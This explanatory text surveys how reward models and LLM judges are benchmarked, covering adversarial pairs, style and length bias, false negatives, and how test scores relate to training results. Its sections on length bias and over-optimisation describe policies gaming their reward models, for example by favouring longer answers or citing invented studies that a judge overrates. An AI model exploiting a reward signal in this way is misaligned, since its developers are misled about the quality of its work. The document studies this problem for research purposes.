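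It is still unclear whether minimal revisions help or harm when the loss is ordinary DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best result with a loss that controls whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely, and Razin and colleagues measured displacement on other data. A direct test would train copies of one policy on the same chosen responses, paired with either close or distant errors, using both DPO and a loss with this control. It should also measure how well the implicit reward ranks new responses, because these experiments scored what the policies write, which is little evidence of how well they judge.

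## Tests of finished judges and evidence from their use

Researchers usually test how well a judge ranks responses by giving it pairs with known labels and counting how often it scores the better response higher. The rejected responses limit what such a test can detect, much as they limit what a judge can learn in training. If every rejected response were as far off topic as the one about boiling water, a judge that couldn't tell true statements about the Moon from false ones could score 100%.

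### Rejected responses that look better

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one response does what the instruction asks. To build the largest subset, Zeng and colleagues matched each instruction with a similar but different one from the same dataset, then paired a weak model's answer to the first with a better writer's answer to the second. The second answer is wrong for the original instruction but tends to be more polished. Nvidia's developers later used almost the same method to build training pairs. Zeng and colleagues discarded candidates that most of their ChatGPT-based judges ranked correctly, then checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed on 94% of a sample, far more often than people do on ordinary preference pairs.

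Two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a public research project, were right on 68% and 70% of 100 ordinary pairs. On the pairs built from similar instructions, they were right only 17.9% and 38.1% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the models were favoring the polished but incorrect answer, possibly because preference pairs usually contain two attempts at the same instruction, and a judge trained on them rarely has to check which instruction a response answers. The filtering also lowers the scores, because it kept pairs that had misled other judges, and reward models may share those judges' biases.

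*RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety, with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), RewardBench combines pairs from two earlier chatbot tests with LLMBar's adversarial pairs, correct and buggy code, and prompts that a model should or should not refuse. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object that tests assembled from existing data often use a strong model for the better response and a weak one for the worse, which lets a judge pick the better response by recognizing which model wrote it.

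Their own test, RM-Bench, takes both responses from the same model, GPT-4o, except for harmful answers, which GPT-4o would refuse to write. For factual questions, they prompted the model to put errors into its good answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used answer keys and unit tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

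Each prompt has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, which give nine comparisons. The normal part contains the three comparisons in which the styles match. The easy part contains the three in which the right answer is more elaborate, and the hard part contains the three in which the wrong answer is. A judge that relied only on correctness would score the same on all three parts, while one that relied only on elaborateness would score 100% on the easy part, 50% on the normal part and 0% on the hard part. The test doesn't perfectly separate correctness from elaborateness, since a short version is a summary and may omit some of the reasoning that shows an answer is right.

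One of their examples resembles the Moon answers. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct sentence has a 50% chance of beating the one-word error and a 46% chance of beating the longer error.

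### The same judges on easier and harder tests

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, ran ten reward models through several tests. The table shows six of them.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
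| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2% | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 84.8% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 51.4% |

InternLM2-20B-Reward scores 17 points lower on the hard part than on the easy part, and the Skywork model scores 47 points lower. The original RM-Bench paper reports a 32-point drop for InternLM2-20B-Reward, with scores of 82.6%, 71.6% and 50.7% on the easy, normal and hard parts. The model does worse on the hard part in both tests, but the size of the drop depends on who ran the test.

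A high RewardBench score did not indicate resistance to style. Across all ten reward models, the correlation between scores on RewardBench and on the hard part of RM-Bench is −0.7. It weakens to −0.4 without the two WildReward models, and the remaining eight are too few to establish a negative relationship.

Peng and colleagues trained the WildReward models on real conversations between users and chatbots. A language model classified each response by how the user reacted, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the reward models were trained directly on these levels, without preference pairs. The researchers suggest that the models are not easily swayed by style because users complain about long answers that are wrong. However, the models also differ from the others in their prompts, loss and base model, so the choice of negatives may not be the reason.

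Style can also mislead a judge into favouring plainer answers. The implicit reward of SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model trained with DPO, did this on RM-Bench, scoring 57.5% on the easy part and 69.4% on the hard part. Liu and colleagues also compared DPO policies with separate reward models trained on the same data. On each of four datasets, the policy's implicit reward ranked the RM-Bench pairs 2 to 5 points more accurately than the separate reward model did. Leaving out the reference model lowered the implicit reward's score by 6 to 14 points. All the reward models in this comparison were weak, scoring between 52% and 60%.

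These scores describe the reward models of their time and are not an upper limit. In 2025, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 88.6 across seven tests, including RM-Bench.

### Tests that still separate judges

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct response against three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Most of its 1,865 prompts came from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots, which makes it less likely that a judge has seen them in training. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the extra rejected responses, because a judge that wins 95% of its comparisons with single rejected responses, and errs independently each time, beats all three only 86% of the time.

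The best overall score in the paper is 84.1%, by Skywork-Reward-V2. The table shows the range for each part among the 21 leading judges.

| Part | Rejected responses | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Comply with a request that calls for a refusal | 88.1–96.9% |
| Focus | Answer a slightly altered prompt | 80.5–98.4% |
| Factuality | Contain errors, some of them requested | 67.4–87.2% |
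| Ties | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 67.2–90.6% |
| Mathematics | Wrong solutions sampled from models | 61.7–89.8% |
| Precise instructions | Break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 35.0–66.3% |

These judges now score about the same on the safety part, but their scores on precise instructions still differ. As in LLMBar, the wrong answers in the focus part are responses to a similar but different prompt, though the focus part doesn't use LLMBar's filter to select pairs that fool a judge. Reward models from 2023 did worse than chance on such pairs in LLMBar, and most of the leading reward models now get over 90% of the focus part right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, has the lowest focus score and the highest mathematics score.

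The ties part tests how a judge scores several correct answers to the same question, which ordinary pairs cannot test. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct answers to a request to name a colour of the rainbow, so a judge should score both above any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues also check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right ones. A judge trained on many false negatives might fail this check because it has learned to prefer one correct answer to another for no good reason.

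*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) made hard pairs by sampling several GPT-4o answers to each difficult question and keeping the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The wrong answers are therefore a model's natural errors, in the same style as the right ones. Five leading reward models scored between 59% and 64% on the 350 pairs, and four of the five scored exactly 50% on the coding pairs. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, scored 80.9% overall and 100% on code.

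Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models can perform comparably to much more powerful language models, but the paper's scoring method favours the reward models. They showed each pair of responses to a language model in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A language model that chose at random each time would therefore score 25%, while a reward model that assigned random scores would get 50%.

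Plan-RewardBench, from *Aligning Agents via Planning*, applies the same idea to complete records of an agent's work, including its use of tools. About 70% of the records come from ordinary runs by different models, 22% are good records edited by a language model, and 8% contain faults inserted by fixed rules, such as dropping one of the user's constraints or repeating a failed tool call unchanged. The models that scored the records were not the ones that produced them, and two people who checked a sample agreed well on which record was better.

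The language model Qwen-Plus had the highest average, 70.0%, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.2%. Most of the differences between judges do not show in the averages. On 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, GPT-5 scored 84.8% and Qwen-Plus 55.9%, while the reward models that output only a number scored between 49% and 59%. The rejected records in these pairs are on average nearly twice as long as the chosen ones, so a preference for longer records may explain some of the failures.

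Judges in this test tended to reward unnecessary tool calls and pointless retries, which look like the effort that usually accompanies success in agent records. The robot reward models that kept giving high scores after the lid hit the bowl made a similar mistake. The main results group the pairs by task, so they don't show whether edited records are harder to reject than naturally flawed ones.

### Pairs without factual errors

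Most of these tests use rejected responses that contain a definite fault. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such faults from WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. Twenty models wrote the texts. A filter removed those with bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the lengths were not too different.

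Four reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they decide, averaged 64.6%, with scores from 50.3% to 81.8% across the two languages. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% average with 81.8% for generative models, but the higher figure is one model's English score. RM-Mistral-7B, a number-only model, scored 62.6% in English, as good as the second-best generative model.

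Writing out reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make a language model a good judge. Fourteen general language models averaged 53.9% as judges, and those with extended reasoning did no better than the others. The successful generative model also differs from the models that output only a number in its base model and training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether its lead comes from the form of its output.

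Two problems make the averages less certain. Two of the number-only models have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres and the same English average, probably because of a copying error. The length matching is also loose, since the chosen English texts vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones. Even so, the low scores of most number-only judges fit the idea that training on rejected responses with obvious faults does little to help a judge choose between two faultless texts.

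### From a low score to its cause

A low score shows that a judge cannot reliably make some distinction, but the cause could be something other than its training negatives, such as limited ability. Tan and colleagues had language models solve the JudgeBench questions and found that a model's accuracy as a solver was close to its accuracy as a judge. GPT-4o, for example, scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge. If a model can't work out the answer, better negatives in its judge training may not help much. Malik and colleagues found similar evidence in mathematics when they trained reward models from different starting models. Those based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those based on Llama models ten times as large, and the choice of preference data made no consistent difference.

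A judge's score can also drop when the test pairs come from a different source, even if its training stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64.3% of the JudgeBench pairs, which GPT-4o wrote, but on only 44.8% of similar pairs made from its own answers.

Outsiders often can't check a reward model's training data. InternLM2-20B-Reward's scores on RM-Bench show that it relies on style, but its training pairs are private. The rejected responses in those pairs may have been plainer than the chosen ones, or the model may have acquired its style preference before it was trained on any pairs.

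To establish the cause, a developer has to change the training data and test again. Peng and colleagues did this with a small group of false negatives. Users sometimes complained when a chatbot rightly refused a sensitive request, so the refusal entered the data as a bad response. The researchers found and corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of about 186,000. On RM-Bench's pairs about harmful requests, their 4-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time when trained with the correction and 28.5% without it. On harmless requests that sound alarming, the correction lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. Correcting about 0.3% of the labels thus moved the boundary between answering and refusing, while scores on chat, mathematics and code changed by at most a point.

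In Malik and colleagues' experiments, one public collection of preference pairs was better for focus and safety, another was better for factuality, and combining them gave the best average for every starting model. The choice of data affected the results here too, but the effect can't be attributed to the rejected responses alone because the collections also differ in their prompts and chosen responses.

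### Length bias and over-optimisation

A fault that barely affects a judge's test results can have a large effect once a developer uses the judge to choose responses or train a model. The best-known example is the preference for length that Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained policies with reward models from three preference datasets and found that much of the increase in reward came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the model before reinforcement learning. A language model judged that improvement, so the evaluation may have had the same bias.

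Liu and colleagues later compared four reward models with the policies trained on them. The better a reward model did on the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, the less its policy's score in a separate evaluation depended on length and formatting. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if policies learn biases from their reward models.

Over-optimisation is the more general problem: beyond some point, a policy's reward keeps rising while its quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller ones on its labels. They could then follow both the small model's reward and the "true" reward as they optimised a policy more strongly. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one,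 the true reward followed

d(α − βd) for Best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. With Best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and has lost all its gains by d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training comparisons allowed a higher peak.

A judge with a rare blind spot can score well on a test and still often select bad answers. Suppose a judge ranks every response correctly except those that cite an invented study, which it scores above all others. If 2% of the rejected responses in a test cite one, the judge's accuracy is 98%. If 2% of a policy's answers also cite one, Best-of-16 selects such an answer 28% of the time and Best-of-128 does so 92% of the time.

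Reinforcement learning makes the policy cite invented studies more often. With a KL penalty of strength β, a score advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of an invented study by e^(2/β) in the optimal policy. A starting share of 2% rises to 53% if β is 0.5, and to nearly 100% if β is 0.1.

The rejected responses used in training offer little protection if they came from the original policy, because perhaps one in fifty or none of them cited an invented study. As the policy's training continues, it produces more of the responses that the judge was least trained to mark down. This may have ruined the policy that Xu and colleagues trained on an ordinary reward model without a penalty.

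### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

A developer can respond by collecting new comparisons from the changed policy, so that its new faults appear among the rejected responses. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, and it clearly helped with summaries but made practically no difference for simple changes of style. Anthropic did it about once a week in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies, and the developers added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained both the reward model and the policy.

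The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. At first both reward models scored the policy's responses similarly. Later, the one used in training gave them higher scores than the other did, so part of the apparent progress came from the policy exploiting that model's particular errors. The researchers attributed such errors to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring responses, which newer policies could supply.

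To test whether fresh comparisons helped because they were better or only because they added data, they trained two policies with the same settings and equally large datasets. One dataset contained only comparisons from the early models. The other contained equal parts of these, comparisons of responses selected by Best-of-N, and comparisons from the updated policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but the chosen responses improved along with the rejected ones, and the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

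A judge refreshed in this way may do worse on general tests. Li and colleagues trained a judge on one policy's checked errors, and it scored lower on a benchmark than judges trained on edits but was better at selecting that policy's captions. Refreshing the judge also gets harder as the policy improves, because people then have to compare two good responses, and the hardest pairs have the noisiest labels.

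### Whether test scores predict results in use

Studies of this question seem to contradict one another:

| Study | Test | Use of the judge | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16, 113 reward models | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Reinforcement learning, 17 reward models | Weak scores predict weak results; otherwise little relation |
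| Liu and colleagues | RM-Bench | Reinforcement learning, 4 reward models | Correlation of 0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues | RewardBench | The same | Correlation of 0.21 |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | RewardBench | Reinforcement learning, top reward models | Negative correlation |

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) also reports only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and finds that policies trained on equally accurate reward models can differ considerably.

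Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of reward models. The 113 in the first row range from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation more likely. Among top models, differences in accuracy are small, and other properties can outweigh them. The correlations of 0.55 and 0.21 are very uncertain. Their reported p-values of 0.07 and 0.51 are consistent with a calculation from twelve data points, which would be four reward models on three kinds of task. Results from the same reward model are also not independent.

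How the judge is used matters more. Best-of-16 can move a policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 1.8, so the judge compares ordinary responses from one model, much as it does in a test. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score differences, which accuracy ignores. A judge that scores a policy's good responses 3.01 and its bad ones 3.00 is perfectly accurate but gives the policy little training signal. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Razin and colleagues that the variance of a judge's scores affects training in this way.

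In the researchers' own reinforcement learning experiments, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the 60.3 that DPO reached. But the researchers reported the best point in each training run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that kept its gains. The results would therefore not show differences in how well the reward models withstood over-optimisation.

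Several of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had started from a version of Llama trained by Meta, while the policy came from the Tülu series, which descends from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Changing the prompts also changed the rejected responses, which may have contributed to the drop. Rejected responses are less likely to explain the effect of the starting model, because the researchers used the same few preference datasets throughout. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model.
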